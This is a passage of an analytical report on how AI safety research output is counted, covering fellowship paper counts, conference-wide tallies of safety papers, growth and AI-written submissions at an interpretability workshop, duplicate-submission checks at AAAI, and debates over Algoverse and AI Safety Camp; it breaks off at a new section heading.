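LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London, comes closest to building the paper count into its design. LASR says each team of three or four people works toward one paper, which may be a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper. A cohort that keeps to this plan produces between 25 and 33 papers per 100 participants, about the same as MATS's advertised ratio, and no team gains by splitting its study. Because a preprint is enough, almost any completed project will qualify. LASR also cites results that are harder to achieve, including three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025. In an earlier notice, it advertised that NeurIPS workshops had accepted all five of its 2024 papers. LASR devotes the program's first week to judging which projects are worth doing, reasoning that two equally well-executed studies can differ enormously in importance.

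SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is a remote, part-time program whose participants commit 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, which survives as a copy outside the program's usual site, promises that most projects lead to published papers or preprints. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects. If all of them ran and the promise held, one round would produce at least 66 papers or preprints. That many could strain reviewers even if nobody split findings across several papers.

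The Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the AI company Anthropic, reports the share of its fellows who publish. For a funder worried about split findings, this is a better measure than the total number of papers. If four fellows run a study together, the share who have published is 100% whether they write one paper or five. A program could still inflate the share by adding idle fellows to a successful team's paper.

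In its recruiting notice for cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows had produced papers. In a later notice, when the program had had more than 200 fellows, it put the share with "published work" at over 65%. Quality may not have dropped, since the wording changed and a growing program always has many recent fellows with unfinished papers. Anthropic also reports that over 35% of past fellows later joined the company full-time, and that one fellow's method for blocking new ways around a model's safeguards became a key component of the protections on its deployed models. It does not require applicants to have published papers.

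OpenAI's similar fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI (2026) expects each fellow to finish with a substantial research output, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. A fellow can therefore build a tool other researchers need without also presenting it as several papers.

ERA, a fellowship for research on AI risks and governance, makes its case without a paper count. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* says the program has supported more than 200 fellows, then relies on testimonials and a list of where alumni work. This evidence is no easier to check than a paper count, because the list covers only selected alumni and the testimonials come from grateful former fellows, who are not independent.

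### Whether papers are the right thing to measure

Some people who recommend talent programs to donors think fellows' public output is a poor measure of success. They would look at where participants work soon after the program and how able they are. They have a good case, since a fellow who goes on to advise a government may publish nothing, and a security researcher's best work may have to stay secret. MATS makes this point in the notice for its new Residency, which funds experienced researchers for 6 to 24 months. MATS opens the notice with its 215 papers, but then tells applicants that quality matters more than formal publications and that many strong candidates have done their best work in private.

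Job placements do not show what people do in the job. Someone at an AI company may be making its models safer or only more capable, and their public research is one of the few ways to find out. Two fellowships can also count the same placement if the person attended both. Direct assessments of ability have problems too. MATS asks mentors to rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. It found that a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation in these ratings, which suggests that mentors who like a fellow rate them highly on everything.

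A sensible funder would therefore look at papers as well as jobs and mentors' opinions, but would read two or three of the papers and ignore how many there are.

### What funders ask for

It is much harder to find out what funders do in practice. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a large philanthropic funder. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes projects it has supported, including training and mentorship programs, events, groups, and resources such as blog posts and podcasts. Much of this work would never produce a research paper.

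MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a placement with the funder's technical safety team and partly describes how the team assesses grants. For grants that the team seeks out itself, the fellow would assess how important, neglected and tractable a project is, and interview outside experts. A count of past papers would be a poor substitute for this judgment about the problem and the proposed work. The fellow would also help process unsolicited proposals, where a track record may be the first thing an assessor sees.

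*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, predicts that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, to dozens or hundreds of people. Somebody with that workload doesn't have time to study every paper on every applicant's list. They may judge applicants by the length of the list instead, but they may equally call a researcher they trust, who would not be impressed by splitting findings across several papers.

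Other funders have also supported the fellowships. Apart has received money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from AI, and one of its teams won £60,000 in research funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Apart does not report what either funder considered when making its decision.

The records show that fellowships count and advertise papers, and that at least one has scored applicants on them. They do not link any grant to a paper count, or show that any fellow split a study to raise one. Evidence of such a link would be an assessment in which a grantmaker cites the number of papers as a reason to renew or refuse funding. To show whether fellows split studies, the programs would need to list their publications by project.

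## How many papers there are and who submits them: field-wide counts and one workshop

Fellowships produce only some of the field's papers. A wider count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which collected 69,290 papers accepted to the main programs of ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four are large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing, and three cover the social effects of AI. Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to know how often safety research deals with harm to Black people, so they first had to find the safety papers.

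| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

(The 126 papers for 2021 and 2022 are what remains of the six-year total, 2,182, after subtracting the other years.)

The number of safety papers accepted at the ten conferences rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. This is the product of a 2.9-fold rise in accepted papers of all kinds and a 13-fold rise in safety's share of them. The rising share contributed far more, since the conferences would have accepted only about 99 safety papers in 2025 if safety had kept its 2020 share.

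The conferences had been growing for years before that. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, although one of the five conferences it covers did not meet in 2014. Silva and Oduro found that AI ethics papers, which the same conferences accept, rose from 318 to 1,213, only a little faster than the conferences grew.

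Splitting cannot explain much of the 38-fold rise from 2020 to 2025. Even if nobody split a study in 2020 and every safety paper accepted in 2025 was half of one, there would still be 641 studies in 2025, 19 times as many as in 2020. These papers also passed full review, which should screen out some of the papers that report very small parts of a study. A more likely explanation is that people moved into the field and found more to study. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after chatbots reached a mass audience, and work on attacking or constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025.

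Other topics' shares of safety papers fell, but their paper counts did not. Interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%, while the number of papers rose from about 19 to more than 400. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of the field, fell from 18% to under 1%, but went from about six papers a year to about eight.

### How sensitive the 38-fold figure is

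Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract. They defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. In a first pass, the model sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They instructed it to keep doubtful papers as safety or ethics, because a paper dropped at this stage would not be considered again. This pass labeled 3,172 papers as safety. In a second pass, the model rated whether safety was each paper's main goal, an equal goal or a side note. Removing the papers that treated safety as a side note left 2,182.

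A second language model, from another developer, agreed with 98% of the first-pass decisions to keep or drop a paper. On the second pass it agreed 85% of the time, but most papers pass, so two models would often agree by chance. One of the two researchers then looked at 34 papers on which the models disagreed in the second pass, and agreed with the original model on 29.

That second pass greatly changes the growth rate. According to Silva and Oduro, the share of papers that survived it was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the first-pass share in every year. This implies that the first pass counted 2% or slightly more of all papers as safety in 2020, and about 8% in 2025. By the first-pass count, safety's share rose about fourfold instead of 13-fold, and the number of papers rose about tenfold instead of 38-fold. The share rose by about six percentage points on either count, but the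 growth rates differ because many of the papers that touched on safety in 2020 did so only in passing.

The 2020 figure is also so small that a few errors would noticeably change the growth estimate. Ten more safety papers that year would cut the rise from 38-fold to 29-fold. It is safer to say that the count grew from almost nothing to more than a thousand papers a year than to give an exact multiple.

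The count also leaves out much of what safety researchers write. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, preprints, journals, company reports, and conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. They found only 28 papers in six years on four topics combined: controlling untrusted AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Readers of the AI Alignment Forum would be surprised by so low a number, and some of the missing work is probably in the sources that were excluded.

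### Why other counts give different totals

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. They ended up with 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. They left out preprints, partly because authors often post a paper on arXiv while they wait for a conference's decision, so including preprints could count the same paper twice.

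For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) selected papers by institution instead of by conference. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability.

| Count | Where the papers came from | Safety papers | All papers | Share |
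|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 | 69,290 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020 to 2025, without NeurIPS and ICML 2025 | 2,874 | 102,329 | 2.8% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Five companies and six universities, January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 9,439 | 12.5% |

The two conference counts are similar in size but largely cover different papers. Silva and Oduro checked how their own first pass had classified 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety. It had put only 27% in safety, with 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. Roytburg and Miller had included subjects such as the robustness of image classifiers and the verification of software, and some of their matches used safety vocabulary in another sense. The two teams agreed much more about ethics.

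Strauss and colleagues found a far higher share mainly because they counted only generative AI papers, which leaves out most of machine learning, and because they defined safety broadly, as any work that makes models safer or more reliable, including after release. A study of a chatbot's medical errors could qualify. Their sources included preprints and research posts on company websites.

A donor who hears a total for safety research papers should therefore ask what it includes. Someone could raise the total just by counting robustness research or preprints.

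For most of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half a paper. This guarded against one kind of inflation and reduced the totals by about two-fifths. It would not have revealed splitting, because a team that turned one study into three papers would still have received credit for three papers in total.

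### One workshop's submissions

Counts of accepted papers also leave out most of what authors write. ICLR (2026), for example, accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions. The program chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop analyzed every paper it received in its first three editions, which allows a closer look at submissions in AI safety. The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, and the last two editions were only seven months apart.

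The share of workshop submissions with a single author rose from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Over the same period, the share whose first author was also first author of another submission to the same edition rose from about 6% to 19%. One person was first author of six. Single-author papers also increased 13-fold in one year at TMLR, a machine learning journal.

These percentages can be turned into rough numbers of papers.

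| | 2024 | 2026 | Increase | Share of the workshop's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 143 | 801 | 658 | 100% |
| Single-author papers | 13 | 192 | 179 | 27% |
| Papers by repeat first authors | 9 | 152 | 143 | 22% |

The last two rows cannot be added together, because somebody who submits three papers alone appears in both. Even if they did not overlap, about half of the growth would still have come from papers with several authors and a first author who submitted only once.

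The 22% also overstates how much repeat first authors added, since each of them would presumably have submitted one paper anyway. They submitted 152 papers in 2026, six of which came from one person. If the others submitted two each, there were 74 people in the group, and 78 of the papers were extras, meaning papers beyond each person's first. If the others submitted five each, or as close to that as the total allows, there were about 31 people and 121 extras. The extras therefore account for between 11% and 18% of the growth. With a limit of one first-author paper per person, the workshop would still have received about 680 to 720 submissions, roughly five times as many as in 2024.

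The workshop grew mainly because more people submitted to it. The chairs thought much of the growth came from the expansion of a young field and that AI tools had probably contributed by making papers easier to produce, but they did not try to separate the two effects. AI tools could also explain some of the new submitters, since someone who could not have finished a paper alone in 2024 may manage it with a coding agent in 2026.

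The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 papers before review. They ran one automated screen for abstracts that seemed heavily AI-written and another for invented references, and a chair then looked at every flagged paper. They rejected a paper only if its abstract was incomprehensible or its references included egregious fabrications. Neither screen checked whether findings had been split across several papers, so a clearly written paper with real references would have passed both even if it reported only part of a study.

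The workshop had room for roughly 200 posters at the venue. In 2026 the chairs did not want to reject papers that met the quality bar just for lack of space, so they accepted the ones that didn't fit as virtual posters. This is fairer to authors, but it means that a fellowship's total of workshop papers can rise just because space no longer limits how many papers a workshop accepts.

Workshop and conference totals can also include the same papers. In its call for papers, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS welcomed papers under review at the main conference.

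### AI-written papers and AI-written reviews

The chairs measured AI writing with Pangram, a commercial detector, following a method that NeurIPS (2026) had applied to its position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. Pangram cuts a paper into chunks and estimates the probability that each contains AI-written text. The paper's AI-text score is the percentage of its chunks with a probability above 0.75.

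NeurIPS had first tested the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before the release of ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. In a small test on ten human-written passages, proofreading and light copy-editing by a language model did not trigger the detector. But chunk size greatly affects the scores. With Pangram's usual chunks of 250 to 350 words, 43% of the 2026 position papers scored at least 90%, compared with only 13% when the chunks were about 100 words. Scores from two venues are therefore comparable only if both used the same chunk size.

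Workshop papers that did better in review tended to have lower Pangram scores. More than 90% of the spotlight papers, the reviewers' favorites, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged, and scores rose with each lower tier, down to the rejected papers. The desk-rejected papers also scored high, but that is partly circular, because the chairs had used Pangram to choose some of the papers they examined for desk rejection. The pattern among papers that went to reviewers is better evidence, but it does not show that AI writing made papers worse. People with weak results may rely more on AI to write them up, and reviewers may mark a paper down because it sounds like a chatbot.

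Single-author papers and papers by repeat first authors scored higher than average. This fits the prediction that people submit more papers when writing takes less effort, but it doesn't show whether the extra papers came from extra studies.

Reviewers used AI as well. In 2024, almost every review read as human-written. By 2026, half had at least one chunk flagged as AI-written, and 17% were flagged throughout. The chairs checked whether AI-written reviews gave AI-written papers higher scores. They excluded ambiguous cases, counting a paper as AI-written only if at least three-quarters of its chunks were clearly AI-written, and a review only if every chunk was. AI-written papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones.

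That gap could arise if the two kinds of review covered different papers, so the chairs also compared reviews of the same paper. Twenty-four AI-written papers had at least one review of each kind. On average, the AI-written reviews scored these papers 1.38 points higher and were more favorable on all four component ratings.

This is a better comparison, but it covers only 24 papers, and the chairs could not randomly assign reviewers to use AI. Reviewers in a hurry may be both more lenient and more likely to delegate the review to a chatbot. If the difference comes from the AI, it adds to the incentive to submit quickly written papers, because some will go to reviewers who hardly read them. Papers split from a larger study would benefit as much as any other thin paper.

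### Why repeat first authors are only a rough guide

A person can be first author of two papers because they did two studies, so the rise from 6% to 19% does not necessarily mean that splitting has increased. Citron and Ginsparg (2014), in *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, describe two arXiv authors who each submitted about 1.2 articles a month for more than twelve years. One had reused earlier text in only 6 of 217 articles, while the other did it habitually.

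The 19% also excludes the most natural way for a team to split its work. If the three fellows with the lie-detecting probes each led a paper on one part of it, none of the three papers would count as a repeat, because each would have a different first author. The figure would also exclude papers that the team sent to another workshop or held back for the next edition.

The figure is still useful because organizers can use a sharp rise in repeat first authors to decide where to look. But someone has to compare two papers directly to find out whether they split one finding between them.

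### Comparing the papers themselves

Overlapping text is the easiest sign of splitting to search for, because authors who divide a study tend to copy the background and methods from one paper to the next. Shared data are stronger evidence, especially if the same experiment appears in both papers or the results match to the last decimal place. A missing citation to the earlier paper matters because authors almost certainly know about their own work.

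Each of these signs can mislead. The fellows might copy two pages of methods into a legitimate follow-up study. Safety researchers often test the same few public models, so a shared model is weak evidence that a study was split. Authors who split a study may still cite each of the resulting papers in the others. Someone checking the fellows' work would want to know whether the papers used the same set of questions and the same trained probes, and whether readers could learn anything from the second paper that they couldn't learn from the first.

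Citron and Ginsparg searched for overlapping text in about 757,000 articles posted on arXiv between 1991 and 2012. They broke each article into sequences of seven words, discarded stock phrases, and looked for the remaining sequences in other articles. They treated a sequence as a stock phrase if at least four unconnected groups of authors had used it. To save memory, they stored only a sample of the sequences, so 100 matches meant that two articles shared roughly 35 sentences.

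About 100,000 pairs of articles with a common author shared at least that much text. Authors reused their own text about ten times as often as text from other people's work that they cited, and about a hundred times as often as text from work they did not cite. Much of this self-reuse was acceptable, because doctoral theses often contain whole articles and researchers publish short and long versions of the same work. After Citron and Ginsparg excluded theses, reviews, conference proceedings and similar documents, fewer than 0.6% of articles shared at least half of their text with other articles.

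They also found that heavy reuse was concentrated among a minority of authors. Of 127,270 authors, about 11% had substantial overlap with their own earlier work in at least 24% of their articles, and roughly 1,000 had it in at least 60%. Articles with more reused text tended to have fewer citations, at least in the part of the collection with good citation data, which was mostly astrophysics and high-energy physics.

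These results are now dated. Most of the articles came from physics and mathematics, and matching seven-word sequences works only if authors copy the words. In 2012, authors who wanted to disguise a reused methods section had to rewrite it by hand, but a language model can now do this in seconds.

Newer methods compare meaning instead. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) examined more than 26,000 papers in eight fields, including machine learning. They converted 160-word passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looked for passages in recent papers whose numbers nearly matched those of passages in earlier papers. They compared the papers from each field and year with 3,000 earlier ones, so that the number of matches would not rise just because the literature had grown.

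The average share of a paper's text that closely resembled a passage in recent work rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% by 2025. In machine learning, it rose about 2.8-fold. Doron-Arad and Mossel found a similar rise among AI papers on arXiv, from about 0.12% to 0.34%, though for arXiv they did let the pool of earlier papers grow. In 2025, a quarter of all papers in the main sample contained at least one match, and very few of the matched papers cited each other.

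Doron-Arad and Mossel compared only papers with no author in common, so their result isn't proof of splitting. They measured how much papers by different teams resemble one another, and the cause could be AI-assisted writing or a more uniform scientific vocabulary. Someone studying splitting could use the same method on only the pairs that share an author.

Evidence about survey papers, which summarize other people's research, has the same limitation. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) compares computer-science surveys on similar topics and finds that their citations overlapped by less than 40% before 2022 and by more than 60% afterwards. Readers are getting more surveys that cover the same research, but different people may have written them.

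### A direct check at AAAI

*AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to measuring splitting in machine learning. It describes how the organizers of AAAI's 2026 conference searched for authors who had submitted overlapping papers to AAAI, or to AAAI and another venue at the same time. The conference had 22,423 papers under review.

They distinguish four kinds of overlap. Exact duplicates are the same paper submitted twice. Obfuscated duplicates present the same solution in different words, often with identical results under a new method name. "Alternative universe" pairs present two slightly different solutions to one problem, tested on the same data but never compared with each other. "Salami" slices describe closely related parts of the same system or solution, often with much shared text.

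The search began with software that scored how similar the titles and abstracts were and picked out pairs of papers with an author in common. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, then compared the full texts and rated the overlap from 0 to 5. Finally, three organizers read the worst pairs and rejected a paper only if all three agreed.

Within AAAI, the model gave 298 pairs a rating of 4 or 5. These pairs involved 545 papers, or 2.4% of those under review. Ordinary peer review had already eliminated 20 of the 41 pairs with the top rating. The organizers read the other 21 and confirmed a violation in 12. Counting overlaps with other venues, they rejected 141 papers. They believe the true number of violations is much higher, probably in the thousands.

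At least 46 of the 141 were exact duplicates of papers submitted to NeurIPS, and Wagstaff and colleagues do not say how many of the others fell into each category, so the 141 is not a count of slices. They let the one paper they specifically describe as a salami slice continue through review. The rules prohibited submitting substantially the same paper twice, and a slice can be different enough to be allowed.

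The 2.4% is not a reliable estimate of splitting either. Most of the flagged pairs had a rating of 4, and the organizers read few of those. They also rejected some papers that the model had rated only 2. The instructions may also have skewed the ratings, because the model had to look for "malicious attempts by the authors to thwart dual submission policies" and reserve the top rating for verbatim reuse. A paper that was openly split from another and written in new words might get a low rating even if it added almost nothing to the other paper.

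Unlike a count of authors, the model flagged specific sections with the same text, the same evaluation or identical results, which people could then check. By the time the organizers were ready to send warnings, 318 of the 545 flagged papers had already been withdrawn or rejected in ordinary review, after reviewers had spent time on them.

The same search would be manageable at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. Its 801 submissions make 320,400 possible pairs, but only a small fraction are likely to share an author, and a few people who know the field could read the most similar ones. They would have to judge whether each paper adds something substantial to the other, which AAAI's organizers did not try to do. They would also need to check submissions to other venues. AAAI checked its submissions against nine other venues, and three-quarters of the papers it rejected overlapped with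 a submission to one of them.

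## Two programs judged by their papers: Algoverse and AI Safety Camp

AAAI's organizers had to read papers side by side to find overlap. People who judge a whole program rarely do that, and often start from its list of papers. In 2024 and 2025, critics judged two programs this way and made opposite complaints. They thought Algoverse, which charges students for help with AI research, seemed to publish far too much. AI Safety Camp, a cheap part-time program for newcomers to the field, seemed to them to publish too little. People argued about these programs because they stood out, so the two cases don't show how often researchers split findings, and splitting wasn't the main complaint about either program.

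### Algoverse and the 113 papers

Kevin Zhu founded Algoverse and recently finished a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Algoverse's *AI Research Program* describes a 12-week online course for high-school students, undergraduates and working professionals. They spend five to ten hours a week on a project in teams of three or four, and a mentor helps each team from choosing a question to submitting a paper. The $3,325 fee covers computing, and some students receive scholarships.

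In December 2025, The Guardian reported that Zhu claimed authorship of 113 AI papers that year, or about one every three days, and that 89 of them were being presented at NeurIPS that week. Landymore's *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* repeats these figures and notes that many of Algoverse's students are co-authors.

The best-known critic is Hany Farid, a professor of computer science at Berkeley. He had written on LinkedIn the month before that he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers a year, and was surprised that someone claimed to have helped research and write that many. He told The Guardian that Zhu's papers were a "disaster" and that Zhu "could not have possibly meaningfully contributed" to them. He was also fairly convinced that the whole operation was "vibe coding", or building software quickly with AI tools. Farid now advises his students not to enter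 AI research, because the frenzy leaves them no time to be thoughtful. NextShark's *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers* adds that the topics included finding nomadic herders in sub-Saharan Africa, evaluating skin lesions and translating Indonesian dialects. Researchers who know those fields said that each normally takes specialized knowledge and years of work.

Zhu would not tell The Guardian whether AI had written the papers. He said that his teams used ordinary tools such as reference managers and spellcheckers, and sometimes language models for copy-editing or clarity. He gave a longer defense in a comment under *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 forum post. He compared the fee to tuition for a small master's program, since it pays for mentors, advice and computing. He said he had seen the few research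 openings at Berkeley go disproportionately to students from privileged backgrounds, and that Algoverse had given opportunities to students from countries such as Egypt, Nepal and Ethiopia. He pointed out that his teams' papers had to meet the same standard as everyone else's, and said he would be happy to see conferences and workshops raise it. He thought The Guardian's account was misleading, partly because he considered the papers a "rounding error" in the growth of submissions.

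Zhu's role helps to explain the number. Algoverse lists him as a program director, alongside principal investigators from universities and from companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If he is named as an author on most of the program's projects, his total will grow with enrollment. That doesn't answer Farid, though, because running a program is different from contributing to each of its studies. The total of 113 is good evidence that he cannot have worked closely on every paper, but much weaker evidence that the papers are bad, since the students and mentors may have done careful work without him.

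### What was on Algoverse's list

In late October 2025, Algoverse (2025) announced that NeurIPS had accepted 60 "unique papers" by 230 of its students, up from seven papers the year before, and that it expected more. The list below the announcement has 63 entries but only 54 different titles, because nine papers appear under two headings each. Algoverse called the list "ongoing", so it may have been missing a few papers. Counting entries instead of titles raises the total by 17%, even if no team split its findings across papers.

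All 63 entries on the list seem to be workshop papers. Their headings look like workshop names, such as "Reliable ML" and "Mechanistic Interpretability", and none refers to the main conference. The Guardian reported 89 papers, however, and the unlisted ones could include other kinds. Algoverse does occasionally produce main-conference papers. Another of its program directors wrote one there that ICML chose as a spotlight.

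Algoverse (2024) announced that six teams had papers accepted at "various NeurIPS 2024 Workshops". A year later it said only that papers had been accepted to NeurIPS, and told readers new to the field that publications there "represent groundbreaking contributions". According to NextShark, Zhu advertised "100+ top conference papers in the past year" on LinkedIn. A high-school student's parents probably wouldn't know to ask which of these were workshop papers, as a machine learning researcher would.

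The advertised success rates have a similar problem. Algoverse reports acceptances for 15 of 22 teams in one 2024 cohort and 14 of 20 in another, about 69% overall. It compares this with the 30% to 50% it considers typical for established institutions at leading conferences. But many of the acceptances it features were at workshops, where acceptance is easier, and a team that submits to several venues has several chances. Still, almost a third of the teams had nothing accepted, so the fee doesn't guarantee a publication.

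The totals suggest that Algoverse's teams mostly didn't split their findings. With 230 students and 60 papers, there are 3.8 students per paper, which is what one would expect if each team of three or four wrote one. If every team had turned its study into two papers, the figure would be about 1.9. At least one pair of papers could be a split finding. Both are about fairness in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and both list only the same two students as authors. However, one of the two is labeled an idea and may just be the proposal that led to the other. Algoverse's total grew mainly because it had more teams.

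The quality of the papers is harder to judge. Reviewers chose several as spotlights, including two under "Mechanistic Interpretability", which is hard to reconcile with the view that they are all a disaster. Algoverse also points out that OpenAI included one team's paper in PaperBench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research. The paper was useful to OpenAI as test material, but its inclusion doesn't confirm its findings.

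Whether Algoverse's output is a "rounding error", as Zhu puts it, depends on the total it is compared with. Landymore gives more than 21,500 submissions for NeurIPS in 2025, and 89 papers would be about 0.4% of that. But Algoverse's papers were concentrated in workshops, which handle their own submissions. Eight are listed under "Mechanistic Interpretability". If this is the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, Algoverse's accepted papers made up 2.5% of its 320 submissions in 2025, and any rejected papers would raise that share. One company would then account for a noticeable part of the reviewers' work, though far too little to explain the workshop's growth.

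### Algoverse's work on AI safety

Algoverse began as a general AI research program, but at least a dozen of the 54 titles are on recognizable safety topics, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Zhu says that many students arrive with a broad interest in AI and that Algoverse can often direct them toward safety research.

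Algoverse also runs a separate AI Safety Fellowship, which is free to participants. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* says it started in the winter of 2025–26 with funding from Coefficient Giving, while Zhu says only that philanthropic organizations pay for it. The principal investigators Algoverse lists include Callum McDougall, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, and Shi Feng, whose university lab studies how people might lose control of advanced AI. Most or all of the 113 papers must have come from work that began before the fellowship, so they are poor evidence of what its funders are getting.

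### AI Safety Camp and the eight papers

AI Safety Camp has run since 2018. Its participants work online in small teams for about three months, usually around ten hours a week, and pay nothing. While MATS matches its fellows with established mentors, the camp lets little-known people propose projects and helps them find teammates. Applicants who want to lead a project must write a plan and explain how the work could reduce the risks from AI.

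AI Safety Camp ran short of money and appealed for donations in 2024. In the online discussion that followed, a safety researcher gave several reasons to doubt the program, including its list of papers. All but two dated from 2021 or earlier. The two newer ones were in what the critic considered a second-tier journal and at a NeurIPS workshop. The critic also objected that the camp had commissioned its own impact assessment. The critic admitted that judging by prestige had flaws, but said the alternative was to rely on a personal opinion that might be biased.

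One organizer replied that the camp didn't steer people toward selective journals or conferences, and that some papers had come out anyway. The organizer argued that most of the safety research people now consider groundbreaking had first appeared outside peer-reviewed venues. An overview that included forum posts listed about 50 outputs from past camps. The organizer did accept papers as part of a "sanity check", since relatively fewer papers, grants and jobs from later camps would have been a bad sign.

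The critic answered that conferences also let newcomers meet experienced researchers, and that peer review is a basic check that work is new, clearly explained and good enough to publish. The critic then compared one of the camp's forum posts with a post of their own, which had taken nine weeks of full-time work and which they considered not quite good enough to publish. The camp's post seemed slightly weaker, although the critic estimated that it had taken 24 weeks. A member of the team thought 12 to 15 weeks was closer, and added that the team had been beginners who spent much of that time learning. This was the most useful part of the exchange because it was about a piece of research instead of a list. But it covered only one post, which the critic had picked because it cited their own work and they could follow it.

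A former participant who had given the camp €5,000 argued that the rate had hardly dropped, since the list had only eight papers in total. Six were from 2018 to 2021, or 1.5 a year, and two were from 2022 and 2023, or one a year. If the camp's chance of producing a paper had been the same in all six years, two or fewer of the eight would have fallen in the last two years about 47% of the time, so eight papers are too few to reveal a decline of this size. The donor also concluded that the number of papers reveals little about how well such a program works, and thought the same was true of safety research organizations.

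The camp's supporters had other evidence. The donor's own camp project was continuing at Apollo Research, a safety organization, and the donor believed that four of the six people on the interpretability team there had attended a camp. Another organizer argued that most of the camp's value was in what participants learned, and that the list left out everything alumni published later. A participant from the 2021–22 camp thought that MATS had more effect but guessed that the camp was roughly fifty times cheaper.

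These testimonials came from people the camp had helped, and those who had lost interest in AI safety were unlikely to join the discussion. The second organizer conceded that it was hard to tell how well the successful alumni would have done without the camp, and mentioned one recent participant who regretted joining because the time would have been better spent elsewhere.

### The camp's funding after the appeal

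The camp survived. Some alumni donated, and the organizers later made another public appeal, *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, for the tenth edition. When a commenter there asked why Coefficient Giving had not funded the camp, an organizer replied that, for one thing, the camp had not applied because the funder's grant programs didn't match what the camp did. If so, the length of the camp's publication list was not the reason. In the same discussion, a former participant recalled a first follow-up grant of about $125,000 for work connected with a camp project, a kind of result that a list of papers leaves out.

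An eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* lists 27 projects, ranging from interpretability to campaigns for a pause in AI development, and says alumni have founded 10 organizations and found 43 jobs in AI safety. Some projects had little to do with papers. Groundless, a group that recruited through the camp, wanted one of its teams to make bets and forecasts about whether AI systems would keep struggling to have integrity, and to write explainers and replies to counterarguments.

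### Who pays, and for what

| | Algoverse's paid program | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Students, at $3,325 each unless they have a scholarship | Donors |
| What participants are offered | Help with writing a paper and submitting it to a conference | A project, a team and practice in safety research |
| Who checks the work | Mentors, then reviewers, mostly at workshops | Organizers check the plan, and forum readers may comment on the results |
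| What the critic counted | The founder's papers in one year: 113 | The program's papers in about six years: 8 |
| What the critic concluded | Nobody could have contributed properly to so many | Recent output was thin and had not reached top conferences |

Zhu's total covers papers by many teams that list Zhu as an author, while the camp's covers only papers that came directly out of its projects. Paper counts are also a fairer test of Algoverse, which sells help with publishing papers, than of the camp, which never set out to produce them.

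Algoverse's customers have less reason than a safety funder to care what a paper adds to the field. A high-school student applying to good universities can benefit from a workshop paper that nobody reads, and may learn a lot by writing it. Algoverse advertises that earlier authors went on to Stanford and Berkeley. A funder of the free fellowship also gains if the students learn enough to do useful safety work later, but an unread paper does nothing by itself to make AI safer.

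## What researchers say: complaints about low-value papers and the replies

The critics of Algoverse and AI Safety Camp were judging individual programs. Other people have complained about AI safety research as a whole, mostly on LessWrong, where the people they criticize can reply. Some say most papers are trivial or unreliable, and others say the papers address the wrong problems. They mention splitting findings across papers only in passing.

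### A database of nearly 4,000 papers

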